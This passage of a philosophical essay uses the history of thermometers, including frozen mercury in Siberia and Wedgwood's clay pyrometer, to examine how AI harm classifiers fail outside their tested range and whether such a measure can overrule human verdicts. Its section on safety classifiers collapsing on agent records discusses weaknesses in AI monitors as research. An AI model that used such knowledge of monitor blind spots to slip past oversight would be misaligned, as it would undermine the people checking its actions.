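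Even a clear pass does not show that a thermometer is right. Suppose someone replaced every number on Regnault's air thermometers with ten times its square root. Ice would still be at 0 and steam at 100, but the old 50 would become about 71. The two instruments would still pass the test, and the difference between their readings near 340°C would shrink from 0.29 degrees to 0.08. Regnault's results show that something in air thermometers responds reliably to heat, but they don't determine how the numbers should be spaced.

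### Temperature without a thermometer

Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked with Regnault in Paris in 1845. He admired the air thermometer but thought its scale was only "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", because its degrees depended on the behaviour of a particular gas. He looked for a definition that did not depend on any substance, and found one in the theory of heat engines.

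In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot had described an ideal engine. A gas or vapour in a cylinder goes through four stages:

1. It expands while touching a hot body, taking in heat and pushing a piston.
2. It expands further without touching anything, and cools.
3. The piston compresses it while it touches a cold body, and it gives out heat.
4. The piston compresses it further by itself, and it warms up to where it started.

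The engine has no friction, and heat never passes between things at different temperatures, so the engine can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one. Carnot showed that the work such an engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures of the two bodies, not on whether the cylinder contains air or steam.

The proof imagines two such engines working between the same hot and cold bodies, with one engine getting more work from the same heat. The better engine could drive the other backwards, so that the second engine returned to the hot body all the heat the first had taken out. The pair could then produce the leftover work forever without using up any of the hot body's heat. Carnot ruled this out as perpetual motion. In the later theory, which treats work and heat as interchangeable, the extra work would come from cooling the cold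 body alone, which is also impossible.

In 1848 Thomson used this result to define a degree so that a unit of heat passing down through any one degree would produce the same amount of work. He soon had to change the definition because it assumed, as Carnot had, that all the heat entering an engine comes out again, as water does from a waterwheel. The English physicist James Joule convinced him that some of the heat turns into work.

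In 1854 Joule and Thomson, in *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion*, gave the definition that replaced it:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

An ideal engine takes in heat Q₁ from a hot body at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ to a cold body at temperature T₂. If it takes in twice as much heat as it gives out, T₁ is by definition twice T₂. An experimenter can measure heat without a temperature scale, for example by weighing the ice it melts.

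The equation gives only ratios of temperatures, so Joule and Thomson still had to choose the size of a degree. They kept the familiar 100 degrees between melting ice and steam. If an engine running between them takes in 1.3654 times as much heat as it gives out, then the temperature of ice is 100/0.3654, or about 273.7, and that of steam is 373.7. For every 373.7 units of heat it takes in, the engine gives out 273.7 and turns the other 100 into work.

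Neither definition depends on a particular substance, but the two give different temperatures. Where the air thermometer read 200°C, the 1848 scale gave about 180. Joule and Thomson recognized that many definitions would be equally independent of substances. They preferred the 1854 one because experiments had shown that it would nearly match the air thermometer, and they wanted to stay close to existing practice. Their choice therefore depended on an existing instrument, even though the scale's definition does not.

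### Correcting the air thermometer

Nobody could build a perfectly reversible engine, so Joule and Thomson needed another way to apply their definition. They found it by considering an imaginary gas, now called an ideal gas. When it expands at a constant temperature, it turns all the heat it absorbs into work. Its pressure multiplied by its volume is also proportional to the temperature on a gas thermometer, *t*, counted from the point where the pressure would vanish. If the gas expands from volume *v*₀ to *v*₁, the work it does is:

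W = k*t* × log(*v*₁/*v*₀)

Here k is a constant. In Carnot's engine, the ratio *v*₁/*v*₀ is the same when the gas takes in heat as when it releases heat. The heat is therefore proportional to *t* in both cases, so Q₁/Q₂ equals *t*₁/*t*₂. A thermometer filled with an ideal gas would thus give the absolute temperature exactly.

Joule and Thomson then had to find out how far real air departs from an ideal gas. They pumped air through a copper coil in a water bath to bring it to a known temperature, then forced it through a plug of cotton wool or silk. An ideal gas would come out at the temperature it went in, but real air comes out slightly cooler because some of its energy goes into pulling its molecules apart.

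Joule and Thomson were measuring a cooling effect that was small and easy to miss. Opening or closing a valve made the air temperature fluctuate for up to half an hour, so they ran the pump for at least an hour and a half before taking readings. With a tightly packed silk plug and a pressure of about 79 pounds per square inch, the air cooled from 15.48°C to 14.37°C. In the 1862 part of *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion*, they restated the cooling as 0.0176 degrees per pound of pressure difference, compared with 0.0833 for carbon dioxide.

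From the cooling and from Regnault's data on air, they calculated what an air thermometer would read at various absolute temperatures:

| Degrees above melting ice, absolute scale | Air thermometer at constant volume |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 40.04 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 199.82 |
| 300 | 299.59 |

Between freezing and boiling, the air thermometer was always wrong by less than a twentieth of a degree. Mercury thermometers agree closely with air thermometers in this range, so the 12°F error that Dalton claimed in the middle of the scale did not exist. Modern measurements show that water's specific heat varies by only about 1% between freezing and boiling, so equal weights of ice-cold and boiling water would settle within about a tenth of a degree of 50°C if no heat escaped. De Luc's assumption was very nearly right, but Dalton's objection was still fair because De Luc had no way to show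 that the assumption was right.

The correction itself looks circular. Joule and Thomson measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers, and the formula for correcting a gas thermometer contains the absolute temperature, which is what the correction is supposed to find. NYU's notes on Chang's fourth chapter describe how Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier dealt with this in the 1880s. They wrote the law for a real gas as:

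pv = (1 − φ)RT, with φ = 0.001173 × (p/p₀) × (T₀/T)³

R is a constant, p₀ is normal atmospheric pressure, T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice, and φ measures how far the gas is from ideal. The first calculation of φ uses the uncorrected air thermometer reading in place of T. The resulting φ gives a corrected temperature, which can be put back into the formula to get a better value of φ, and so on.

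This works because φ is tiny and changes slowly with T. According to the formula, an air thermometer kept at normal pressure reads about 199.92 when the absolute scale is 200 degrees above melting ice, so the first correction is about 0.08 degrees. Repeating the calculation with the corrected temperature changes the answer by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. The reasoning is circular, but not viciously so, because even a fairly bad starting value leads to almost the same result.

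Chang adds two conditions. The corrections have to keep getting smaller for each gas, and thermometers filled with different gases have to approach the same temperatures, since the absolute scale is supposed to be independent of any substance. Joule and Thomson corrected only once and didn't show that either condition was met. Chang also denies that the procedure approaches values that already existed, because he thinks an abstract concept like absolute temperature has no definite values until people have successfully connected it to physical operations. A realist could accept the same corrections as Chang but reply that the bath was just as hot before anyone made that connection.

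Joule and Thomson's estimates show that two results can agree closely and both be wrong. They calculated the absolute temperature of melting ice in two ways and got 273.68 and 273.72, and they thought the value uncertain by two or three tenths of a degree. The accepted value is 273.15, so both results were more than half a degree too high. Their agreement was weak evidence because, as Joule and Thomson acknowledged, both calculations used the same data on how the pressure of air rises with temperature. A third calculation, using a formula from the engineer William Rankine, gave about 272.8, but they considered the data behind that formula insufficient.

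Scientists still separate the definition of temperature from the instruments they use every day. According to Machin, the kelvin has been defined since 2019 by a fixed value of the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy. Britain's National Physical Laboratory has a thermometer that measures temperature from the speed of sound in argon, but one measurement can take a week. Most laboratories use platinum thermometers calibrated at agreed fixed points. At low and moderate temperatures, their readings are within about 0.01 degrees of the absolute scale.

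### What each test could detect

Thermometry needed more than one kind of test. For example, in a bath 300 degrees above melting ice, a mercury thermometer made of crystal and one made of ordinary glass differ by more than four degrees. Comparing instruments of the same type is enough to show that something other than the bath's temperature, in this case the glass, affects their readings.

Comparing sulphur dioxide thermometers with one another might not reveal a fault, because they could all depart from the absolute scale in the same way. Comparing them with air thermometers reveals a difference of two to three degrees, so at least one of the two gases departs from that scale in a way the other doesn't. This comparison alone doesn't show which, but the agreement between air and hydrogen is a reason to suspect sulphur dioxide.

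Joule and Thomson calculated that a constant-volume air thermometer reads 299.59 in the same bath, and a constant-pressure one reads 299.56. The readings differ by only 0.03 degrees, but both are about 0.4 degrees too low. More comparisons between air thermometers would not have uncovered the error. Joule and Thomson pointed out that even complete knowledge of a gas's pressure in every state would not reveal its absolute temperature. Finding the error required a definition of temperature that did not come from air thermometers, and measurements of how much air cools when forced through a plug, which connected that definition to the thermometers' readings.

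## What went wrong when thermometers were used outside their tested range?

De Luc tested thermometers between the freezing and boiling points of water, and Regnault later tested them up to about 350°C. But people also wanted to know how cold Siberia gets and how hot a pottery kiln is. Two of them trusted instruments that nobody had tested at such temperatures, and others accepted the resulting figures for decades.

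### Frozen mercury

In 1733 the Russian government sent the naturalist Johann Gmelin to explore Siberia. At Yeniseisk, in the winter of 1734–35, he saw birds drop out of the air as if dead and smoke that would not rise from the chimneys. His thermometer read −120°F, and he wrote that the instrument, "not subject to the same deception as the senses", left no doubt about the cold.

In 1783 the physician Charles Blagden explained in *History of the Congelation of Quicksilver* that mercury freezes at about −39°F and shrinks sharply as it does so, which can make the column fall by hundreds of degrees even if the air gets no colder. The air at Yeniseisk was probably only a few degrees below −39°F.

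Gmelin had some reason to trust mercury. On a French expedition to Lapland in the 1730s, the alcohol thermometers froze but the mercury ones kept working. The natural philosopher John Desaguliers gave this as a reason for preferring mercury, in a passage that the Teylers Museum quotes.

Gmelin's thermometer also showed warning signs. In November 1737 it stood at −46° for two days, then read −108° at noon and −19° half an hour later. Blagden worked out why. A thin thread of mercury had frozen and stuck in the tube at −46°, while the mercury in the bulb froze and shrank, leaving a gap. As the air warmed, the thread melted first and ran down into the gap, so the reading fell to −108° when it should have risen. Then the mercury in the bulb melted, expanded and rose up the tube again.

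Gmelin even had a chance to see frozen mercury at Yakutsk, when a colleague wrote to him that the mercury in his barometer had frozen. Gmelin doubted this before he arrived, because the walk there had not felt cold enough. He attributed the freezing to moisture left from cleaning the mercury, and reported that the same mercury, once dried, stayed liquid in much greater cold. But he was judging the cold by a mercury thermometer, which could not measure temperatures below mercury's freezing point.

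In Lapland in 1760, an official named Andrew Hellant thought the weather felt much less cold than his thermometers indicated. When the column in one of them sank into the bulb, he thought the thermometer was broken, until he saw that others hanging nearby were also very low. His feeling of cold gave him good reason to doubt his thermometer, although Gmelin's had led him to doubt a colleague who was right.

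### How other instruments exposed the error

Joseph Adam Braun, a professor in St Petersburg, froze mercury by accident in December 1759. He was trying to produce extreme cold with nitric acid and snow, and his thermometer fell to −352°F. When he took it out, the mercury did not move for 12 minutes. Later that month he broke the bulb of another thermometer and found a solid metal that flattened under a pestle. Braun proved that mercury freezes, but he still took the huge drop as a measure of cold and so placed the freezing point far too low.

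The chemist Joseph Black and Henry Cavendish, who had led the Royal Society's committee on boiling points, independently thought of a better way to measure mercury's freezing point. A liquid stays at one temperature while it freezes, as water stays at 32°F until it has all turned to ice. A small thermometer placed in a cylinder of cooling mercury should therefore fall to mercury's freezing point and stay there until all the mercury around it has frozen.

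Thomas Hutchins, governor of Albany Fort on Hudson Bay, tried this in December 1781. *Experiments for Ascertaining the Point of Mercurial Congelation*, by Black and Hutchins, gives his readings minute by minute. In 14 minutes, a mercury thermometer placed directly in the freezing mixture fell from −60° to −448°F, while the one inside the cylinder stayed at −40°. Hutchins also had alcohol thermometers, which do not freeze at these temperatures. According to Blagden, they showed that the mixture never got colder than about −46° on a good mercury thermometer.

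The following month, the air itself was cold enough to freeze mercury. At eight o'clock one morning, Hutchins's four mercury thermometers read −103°, −80°, −42.5° and −42°. By nine, the one at −80° had dropped to −444°, while an alcohol thermometer had risen from −33.5° to −29°. Regnault's test of comparability, which requires instruments of one type to agree, would have revealed the fault that morning. Hellant had also compared thermometers, but he noticed only that they all read low.

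Hutchins's figure of −40° had its own weakness, because it depended on mercury contracting evenly all the way down to its freezing point. De Luc believed that it did, but his mixtures of hot and cold water could not test this. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet used a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current from a heated or cooled junction of two metals. NYU's notes on Chang's third chapter report that he first checked it against an air thermometer in a paste of dry ice. In freezing mercury it gave −40.5°C, close to Hutchins's figure, since −40° is the same temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of the thermocouple's reading. The modern value is −38.8°C, so all seven instruments read more than a degree too low, but they were close enough to rule out Gmelin's figure.

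### Wedgwood's clay

At the other end of the scale, mercury boils long before a kiln is hot enough to fire pottery. In 1782 the English potter Josiah Wedgwood described a thermometer, or pyrometer, that used small pieces of clay. Clay shrinks permanently when fired, so he could let a piece cool and slide it into a tapering channel marked in degrees. The hotter the fire, the further the piece went in. He set zero at a red heat fully visible in daylight. The Royal Society (2023) quotes him calling the clay "a more accurate and extensive measure of heat" than colour.

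The scale worked in his factory, but nobody could convert its degrees into ordinary ones. Wedgwood, in *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire*, tried to solve this in 1784 with a piece of silver, which expands when heated. He measured its expansion in boiling water and at the boiling point of mercury, and found that each division on his silver gauge was worth about 20°F. He then put the silver and the clay into the same oven and took two readings:

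| Clay scale | Silver gauge | Calculated temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 2¼ | 66 | 50 + 66 × 20 = 1,370°F |
| 6¼ | 92 | 50 + 92 × 20 = 1,890°F |

Four clay degrees seemed to equal 520°F, or 130°F each, which gives the conversion:

F = 1,077.5 + 130 × W

Here W is the reading on the clay scale. Wedgwood applied this formula up to W = 240, although his two readings were only four degrees apart. Silver melted at 28 on his scale, which he converted to 4,717°F. The modern figure is about 1,763°F.

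Wedgwood's conversion was wrong even where he had tested it. His silver gauge was still solid at what he calculated to be 1,890°F, so the oven must have been below 1,763°F, the melting point of silver. He could not notice the contradiction, because his own figure for that melting point came from the same conversion.

The error grew at higher temperatures because clay does not shrink at a constant rate as it heats. Le Chatelier later compared old Wedgwood pieces with the scale of an air thermometer. By his figures, one degree on Wedgwood's scale equalled about 90°F between 600°C and 800°C but only about 7°F between 1,200°C and 1,400°C, so no single conversion factor could have worked.

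James Prinsep, in *On the Measurement of High Temperatures* (1828), pointed out a mistake in Wedgwood's table, which has copper melting at a lower temperature than silver. Prinsep, who worked at the mint in Benares, wrote that if both metals are heated in one crucible, the silver flows round the copper before the copper melts. He agreed that the clay pieces were useful for checking whether a fire was hotter or cooler than usual, a comparison that did not depend on the conversion to Fahrenheit.

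### Why the rival methods won

In 1811 the French chemist Guyton de Morveau compared the clay with a bar of platinum and cut the value of each degree from 130°F to 62.5°F. Together with a revised clay reading, this put the melting point of silver at about 1,892°F, much closer to the truth. But Daniell, in *On a New Register-Pyrometer* (1830), noticed that the correction also moved the bottom of the scale, the heat at which metal glows in daylight, to 517°F. That would make glowing metal cooler than melting lead, which is false.

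Daniell measured high temperatures by the expansion of platinum. Two French chemists, Clément and Desormes, instead used the amount of ice that a hot body melted or how much it warmed a known quantity of water. All of these methods gave much lower figures than Wedgwood's:

| Melting point | Wedgwood's clay | Daniell's platinum | Ice or water | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 4,587°F | 2,548°F | 2,294°F | 1,984°F |
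| Cast iron | 17,977°F | 3,479°F | 3,164°F | 2,100–2,190°F |

None of the rival methods had a secure foundation. The platinum method assumed that platinum expands evenly at high temperatures, and the ice and water methods assumed that a hot body's specific heat is constant. Chang writes that each was "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own" (p. 128), and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

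That agreement was still a good reason to prefer them. Uneven expansion in platinum would not affect how much ice a hot piece of iron melts, so there was no obvious reason for the two methods to produce matching errors. Daniell also made his measurements without knowing the French results, so he could not have adjusted his figures to fit. But the methods agreed only roughly, and both gave temperatures hundreds of degrees too high. They were good enough to reject Wedgwood's 17,977°F for cast iron, but not to replace it with an accurate figure.

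### Conformity and overlap

Chang gives two conditions for extending a measure into a new range. The new measure must fit whatever people already know about the property in that range (conformity), and its results must be consistent with those of the old measure where both work (overlap).

Wedgwood's scale failed the first condition because it put copper and silver in the wrong order. The frozen thermometers failed it even more obviously. When Hellant held one in front of a fire, the mercury fell. He could tell something was wrong without knowing the true temperature, because the fire could not have made the thermometer colder.

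People trusted mercury thermometers because they met the overlap condition well at ordinary temperatures. But good results at those temperatures could not have shown how the thermometers would behave at −39°F. Wedgwood tried to make his scales overlap, but he connected them only through the silver and over just four degrees of his clay scale. Chang compares the result to "a bridge made of three twisted planks" (p. 153).

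### Harm classifiers on unfamiliar cases

The tested range of a harm classifier is the set of case types on which developers have compared its output with human verdicts. This range has no single known limit, unlike that of a mercury thermometer. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that existing datasets cover only fragments of the range of harms, so it is unclear how well classifiers work beyond narrow tests.

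The format of a case alone can take a classifier outside its range. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small classifier trained on messages to and from chatbots. They also gave it records of AI agents using software tools, which can contain the same kinds of harm in a very different form. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful cases the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct (100 is perfect), and its calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time has a gap of 30 points.

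| | User messages (four tests) | Agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Original model: F1 | 75–85 | 9.8 |
| Original model: calibration error | 4.5–7.5 | 49.2 |
| Retrained model: F1 | 75–86 | 66.4 |
| Retrained model: calibration error | 4.5–7.5 | 7.9 |

An F1 of 9.8 means that either the original model missed at least nine in ten harmful cases or at least nine in ten of its alarms were false. The calibration error means that the model's confidence was little help in detecting this. Like the frozen mercury, the model still produced definite numbers, even though they no longer measured what its users wanted to know.

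Pham and colleagues' remedy resembles an overlap test. They presented each of 1,000 labelled cases in several formats, including a message, a conversation and an agent record. They then trained the model to treat all versions of a case alike, and penalized it for being more confident than its results across the versions justified. Without the confidence penalty, F1 on agent records was almost the same, but the calibration error was 26.4. So a model can become much more accurate in a new setting while its confidence remains poorly calibrated. The method also assumes that rewriting a case leaves its harmfulness unchanged, and does not test whether the original label was right.

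New kinds of harm do not always cause such a collapse. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a classifier trained without examples of four harmful topics. On three of them it did about as well as a version trained on all the topics, but on copyright violations its accuracy fell to 62.2%.

Results in other languages also vary. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested classifiers that check for a pattern of harmfulness inside a language model. The researchers had located this pattern using widely spoken languages. On two outside benchmarks, the best classifier for Google's Gemma model reached a balanced accuracy of 93.3% and 90.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The best classifier for Meta's Llama reached 76.5% and 71.3%. So developers can't assume that a method that transfers well in one model will transfer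 well in another.

### Discovery or frozen thermometer?

Suppose an AI agent rearranges a clinic's appointments, and a classifier gives the record a high harm score even though everyone who reads it considers it harmless. The classifier may have detected something the readers missed, such as patients losing their places because they cannot travel early in the morning. Or it may be reacting to the unfamiliar format. The score is the same in both cases, and the classifier's confidence is little help because it may be just as unreliable here.

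One way to find out is to make a change whose effect is already known, as Hellant did with the fire. The score should go up if the agent had instead cancelled urgent operations without telling anyone, and down if it had only corrected a spelling mistake in the diary. If the score stays the same or moves the wrong way, that suggests the classifier isn't responding to harm, much as a frozen thermometer doesn't respond to temperature. Another test is to describe the original events in a short message, a format in which the classifier has done well. If the message includes every relevant fact and the score still drops, the original format probably inflated it.

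A second classifier could help, but only if it is unlikely to fail in the same way. Hellant's other thermometers misled him because they contained mercury too, and two classifiers trained on the same labels in the same format may also share a flaw. Asking the clinic which patients missed their appointments would be more informative. If several did, and the score falls when the record shows that they all got new appointments, the discovery becomes much more plausible.

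Developers can also discard evidence that a model is unreliable outside its tested range, much as Gmelin rejected a report of frozen mercury because of a mercury thermometer's reading. When Mistral AI prepared the training data for Shieldstral, it discarded samples whose labels contradicted a language model's classification. This probably removed many mistakes. But if the language model was unreliable on some unfamiliar kind of case, the filtering would also have removed correct human labels that could have exposed the problem.

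## Can a measure defeat the judgments it was derived from?

Some of the checks on the clinic's classifier depend on human verdicts. Its score should go up if the agent had cancelled urgent operations, but only because people already agree that this would be worse. Developers rely on verdicts in the same way whenever they decide that a harm classifier works. This leads to an argument that no classifier could ever show people to be wrong about harm. Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, discusses a similar argument under the name of the primacy worry. Applied to harm, the primacy objection goes like this:

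1. Human verdicts are the only basic evidence about what is harmful.
2. Any other measure of harm, such as a classifier, earns trust only by agreeing with those verdicts.
3. Nobody can have good reason to trust a measure more than the evidence that earned it that trust.
4. Therefore, when a classifier conflicts with a human verdict, nobody can have good reason to side with the classifier.

If the same argument worked for temperature, with sensations in place of verdicts, Sagredo would not have been justified in believing his thermoscope when it contradicted how the fountain felt to him. People now trust thermometers over their skin, so at least one premise must be false for temperature, though it might still be true for harm.

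The third premise is easy to confuse with the false claim that a classifier cannot be more accurate than the verdicts used to justify trusting it. Suppose people are right about 90 of 100 yes/no cases, and a classifier agrees with them on 90. If people are wrong in all ten cases of disagreement, the classifier is right about all 100. If they are right in all ten, it is right about only 80. The rate of agreement is 90% either way, so any reason to think the classifier is more accurate than people would have to come from something else.

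### Introspection in place of touch

Philosophers have debated the objection most fully in discussions about the science of consciousness. In a typical experiment, a shape flashes on a screen. The subject says whether it was a square or a diamond, and then whether they saw it or only guessed. The second answer is an introspective report, a judgment about one's own experience, and it has the role that felt warmth had in thermometry. Researchers can use the answers about shape to calculate how well the subject tells the shapes apart.

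The two measures often agree, but not in blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex can locate and even identify things they deny seeing. Some researchers think these people see unconsciously, while others think they have faint conscious vision that they fail to acknowledge.

The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argued in 2012 that researchers have no principled way to settle such questions. Matthias Michel quotes her in *Calibration in Consciousness Science* and calls this the arbitrariness argument. If introspection is the only method of investigating conscious experience, researchers have nothing to compare it with, so they cannot establish when a report is mistaken. Even extreme biases "cannot be discounted as bad", and any preference for one way of collecting reports over another is arbitrary.

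Irvine later argued that comparing reports with behaviour would not help much. If researchers believe only the reports that match their other evidence, the reports add nothing. Similarly, if developers believe a harm classifier only when it agrees with people, it may save them time, but it can't teach them anything about harm.

Michel thinks the arbitrariness argument rests on the fallacy that an inaccurate procedure is useless for calibrating another. Early users of thermoscopes knew that touch often misled them, but they had no reason to think it was wrong most of the time. When the thermoscope agreed with touch in ordinary cases, it gained some of touch's modest credibility. In the lukewarm bucket, people had reason to distrust touch, and the thermoscope did not have the same fault. People could therefore prefer the thermoscope without knowing any true temperatures, because it was as good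 as touch where touch was believable and better elsewhere.

Michel makes the same argument about consciousness, using two principles that are plausible but have exceptions. The first is that the better someone sees a thing, the more likely they are to be conscious of it. The second is that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. The first principle gives some reason to trust tests of how well subjects tell shapes apart as measures of consciousness, and the second gives a reason to doubt those tests in blindsight. A method of collecting reports that agrees with the tests in ordinary cases and fits the second principle would be better than the tests alone. Michel argues that such a method is possible, but doesn't claim that anyone has found it.

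### What the two hands prove

Mckilliam agrees with Michel's conclusion but denies that the bucket example supports it. Given the principle of single value, one sensation defeats the other, so we use the instrument to find the temperature only after the conflict between sensations has discredited touch. The example therefore shows much less than is needed to refute the primacy objection, which holds that a derived measure cannot defeat a source that does not contradict itself.

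Blindsight is a harder case because the subjects consistently deny seeing anything. Judgments are also consistent in the hardest case for a harm classifier, in which everyone has thought carefully about leaving a baby to cry and concluded that it does no harm. The bucket example doesn't help here because no verdicts conflict.

The principle of single value is also less useful in consciousness science than in thermometry, because researchers collect reports across many trials and people, and the experience itself may differ between them. Similarly, if two annotators disagree about whether a message is harmful, one of them may be wrong, or the message may hurt some readers but not others.

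Mckilliam distinguishes the primacy worry from a worry about arbitrariness, which remains even if a derived measure can in principle defeat its source. In an example he borrows from the philosopher John Pollock, two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, and a listener with no other evidence should believe neither. If one friend has been outside and the other has only read the forecast, the listener should believe the first. Sometimes the choice is just as clear in consciousness science. In Anton syndrome, people with severe loss of vision deny that anything is wrong and make up details of the scene in front of them, and nobody takes their reports at face value. But Mckilliam notes that for blindsight, researchers' choices are likely to follow the theory of consciousness they already favoured.

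### Repeated inference to the best explanation

Mckilliam's answer has two steps. The first is to notice that things that feel hotter also make fluids expand more, which would be an extraordinary coincidence unless a common cause, temperature, produced both the sensations and the expansion. The second is to ask, when a sensation and a thermometer disagree, what would best explain the disagreement.

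He changes the bucket example to show how this works. Someone puts a hand into one bucket and then into another, and the second feels considerably warmer, but a thermometer gives the same reading in both. The two sensations are consistent with each other, since the buckets could have different temperatures. If thermometers and sensations responded to different things, their usual agreement would be inexplicable. The thermometer reading could be faulty, but if nobody can find anything that would have made a normally reliable thermometer go wrong, the best explanation is that the sensation was misleading.

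Sagredo's fountain is a real case of this kind. The water felt warmer in winter than in summer. Because those sensations came months apart, they did not contradict each other, and only the instrument gave Sagredo a reason to doubt them.

Mckilliam applies the method to mental imagery. Some people, called aphantasics, report that they see nothing in their mind's eye. They usually score below 20 out of 80 on a questionnaire about how vivid their images are. Psychologists once had serious doubts about such reports, but have since found physical effects that go with them:

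- If each eye sees a different pattern, people see the two patterns alternately. Imagining one of them beforehand makes it more likely to appear first, but this effect was almost absent in aphantasics.
- Frightening stories raised the electrical conductance of aphantasics' skin much less than that of other people, though frightening pictures affected both groups about equally.
- Most people's pupils respond to the brightness of an object they imagine. Aphantasics' pupils did not, though they responded normally to real objects.

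Suppose someone reports vivid images but shows none of these effects, and the experimenters can find no fault in their tests. Mckilliam thinks the evidence would begin to favour the conclusion that this person is wrong about their own experience. The tests would have defeated a report, even though researchers trust them only because they match most people's reports.

The reverse case is harder, where someone reports no images but shows all three effects. They could be mistaken, or they could have unconscious imagery. As Mckilliam points out, the second explanation implies that some people have only unconscious imagery, and researchers could look for other signs of such a group. If a thorough search found none, error would be the better explanation.

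This answers the third premise of the primacy objection. A large body of judgments gives us reason to trust the measure, which can then defeat a few of them while the rest still support it. It could not defeat most of them, because no agreement would be left to explain. Chang's principle of respect sets the same limit.

The method can also go wrong, as the frozen thermometers show. Hellant thought the Lapland winter felt less cold than his thermometers indicated. He did not know that mercury freezes, and he knew of nothing except cold that could make it fall, so the method would have favored the thermometers, though his feeling was right. Mckilliam accepts that such conclusions are never certain, but this case shows a more specific weakness. Failing to find a fault in an instrument is good evidence that it works only if people know enough about the instrument to recognize the fault. Developers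 know much less about what can go wrong inside a harm classifier than makers knew about thermometers.

Michel describes a second form of calibration that helps with this problem. Researchers work out how a procedure operates and predict what it would do if a particular factor were distorting it, rather than comparing it with another procedure. Makers of caesium clocks, which keep time by the behaviour of atoms, correct for magnetic fields and collisions between atoms in this way. Blagden explained the jumps in Gmelin's readings similarly. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can do this for introspection, which he calls "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti". Judgments of harm probably have just as many influences. But researchers can test for one without understanding all of them, for example by checking whether annotators become harsher late in a shift.

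### A test that outgrew its examiners

Psychologists met the same problem long before in mental testing. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl discussed the Binet scale, an early intelligence test. Psychologists first valued it because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments, and would have dropped it otherwise. But by 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists did not conclude that the test had failed. If they found no mistake in the testing, they asked what was holding back the child's schoolwork or distorting the teachers' judgment.

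Cronbach and Meehl used the thermometer to illustrate how a measure can replace the judgments it was derived from. Mercury's expansion roughly matched felt warmth, but observers agreed more about the mercury than about what they felt. The thermometer also revealed regularities that touch had missed, such as samples of the same material melting at nearly the same reading. Later, the theory that heat is the motion of particles explained why mercury expands, and by then felt warmth hardly mattered as a standard.

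These are reasons to trust the thermometer other than its agreement with touch, so they count against the second premise of the primacy objection. A measure may need to agree somewhat with human judgment at first, and other evidence may then give us more reason to trust it. The constant melting points are especially good evidence, because nobody designed thermometers to produce them.

The Binet scale is a weaker example. A teacher who calls a child stupid may mean that the child does poor work, and a high IQ score does not refute that. The test defeats the teacher's judgment only if both concern the same thing. Similarly, a thermometer reading could refute a physician's estimate of a patient's heat but not an older definition of fever.

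### Stable points in the world

A sceptic could reply that all this shows only that thermometers fit well with the rest of physics. Chang himself denies that scientific progress means getting closer to the truth, in the sense of correspondence with reality. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts Chang's history but argues that successful measurements reveal "fixed points" that are independent of human interests. He uses the term more broadly than thermometer makers did, to mean features of the world that stand in stable quantitative relations to one another, such as the boiling point of water and the freezing point of oxygen.

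One of the two signs of success Isaac looks for is convergence, when methods that rest on different theories give the same value. In the early twentieth century, physicists calculated the number of particles in a standard quantity of matter from the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid, the electric charge on oil drops, and the blue of the sky. These methods gave similar values, although none of them assumed the number in advance. Their agreement could not confirm that matter consists of particles, because they all assumed that it does.

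The other sign is precision, meaning that repeated measurements fall close together. Scientists who are only sorting things can always redraw a category to fit an awkward case. Numbers leave less room for this, because the difference between 100 and 101.232 is fixed before any measurement is made. Investigators measuring the boiling point of water could choose the vessel and where to put the thermometer, but they could not choose to make the readings agree. By 1911 physicists knew the number of particles to four significant figures, and by 2014 to more than nine. Isaac argues that such precision would be impossible if nature were not stable.

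Convergence is less reliable than Isaac suggests if the methods share something. Joule and Thomson's two values for the melting point of ice matched closely but were wrong, and both relied on the same data. Isaac's claim about distances also has a problem, because Regnault's air thermometers would still have passed his test on a scale with different spacing. Precision is good evidence that the points are stable, but weaker evidence that the numbers are correctly spaced.

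Isaac excludes procedures that only sort or rank things, so by his standard a harm classifier's score may not be a measurement of harm. If an operator squared every Shieldstral score and moved the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, every piece of content would keep its label and rank, so nothing the filter does depends on the distances between scores. The score does have a numerical meaning, since training makes it an estimate of the probability that the label is "yes", but that measures how people label content. Convergence between ten classifiers trained on the same labels would not change this.

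### Do verdicts about harm conflict with each other?

If people's moral verdicts contradicted each other as the two hands do, a measure could correct some of them without contradicting them all. Chituc, Crockett and Scholl (2026), in *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime*, report what looks like a dramatic example. In nine experiments, they got people to rate a cruel prank that humiliated someone as at least as immoral as an internationally recognized war crime involving murder.

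The explanation is that people rate things relative to whatever they have in mind for comparison. "Big" means one thing for a pet dog and another for mammals in general, and the meaning of "very immoral" shifts in the same way. In 1999 the psychologist Michael Birnbaum had one group rate how large the number 9 is and another group rate 221, and 9 got the higher average rating. Presumably the first group compared 9 with small numbers and the second compared 221 with numbers in the hundreds.

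A simple model shows how this could happen with moral ratings. Suppose people rate an act from 0 to 10 by comparing it with the worst act of its kind that comes to mind:

rating = 10 × (badness of the act) / (badness of the worst act in mind)

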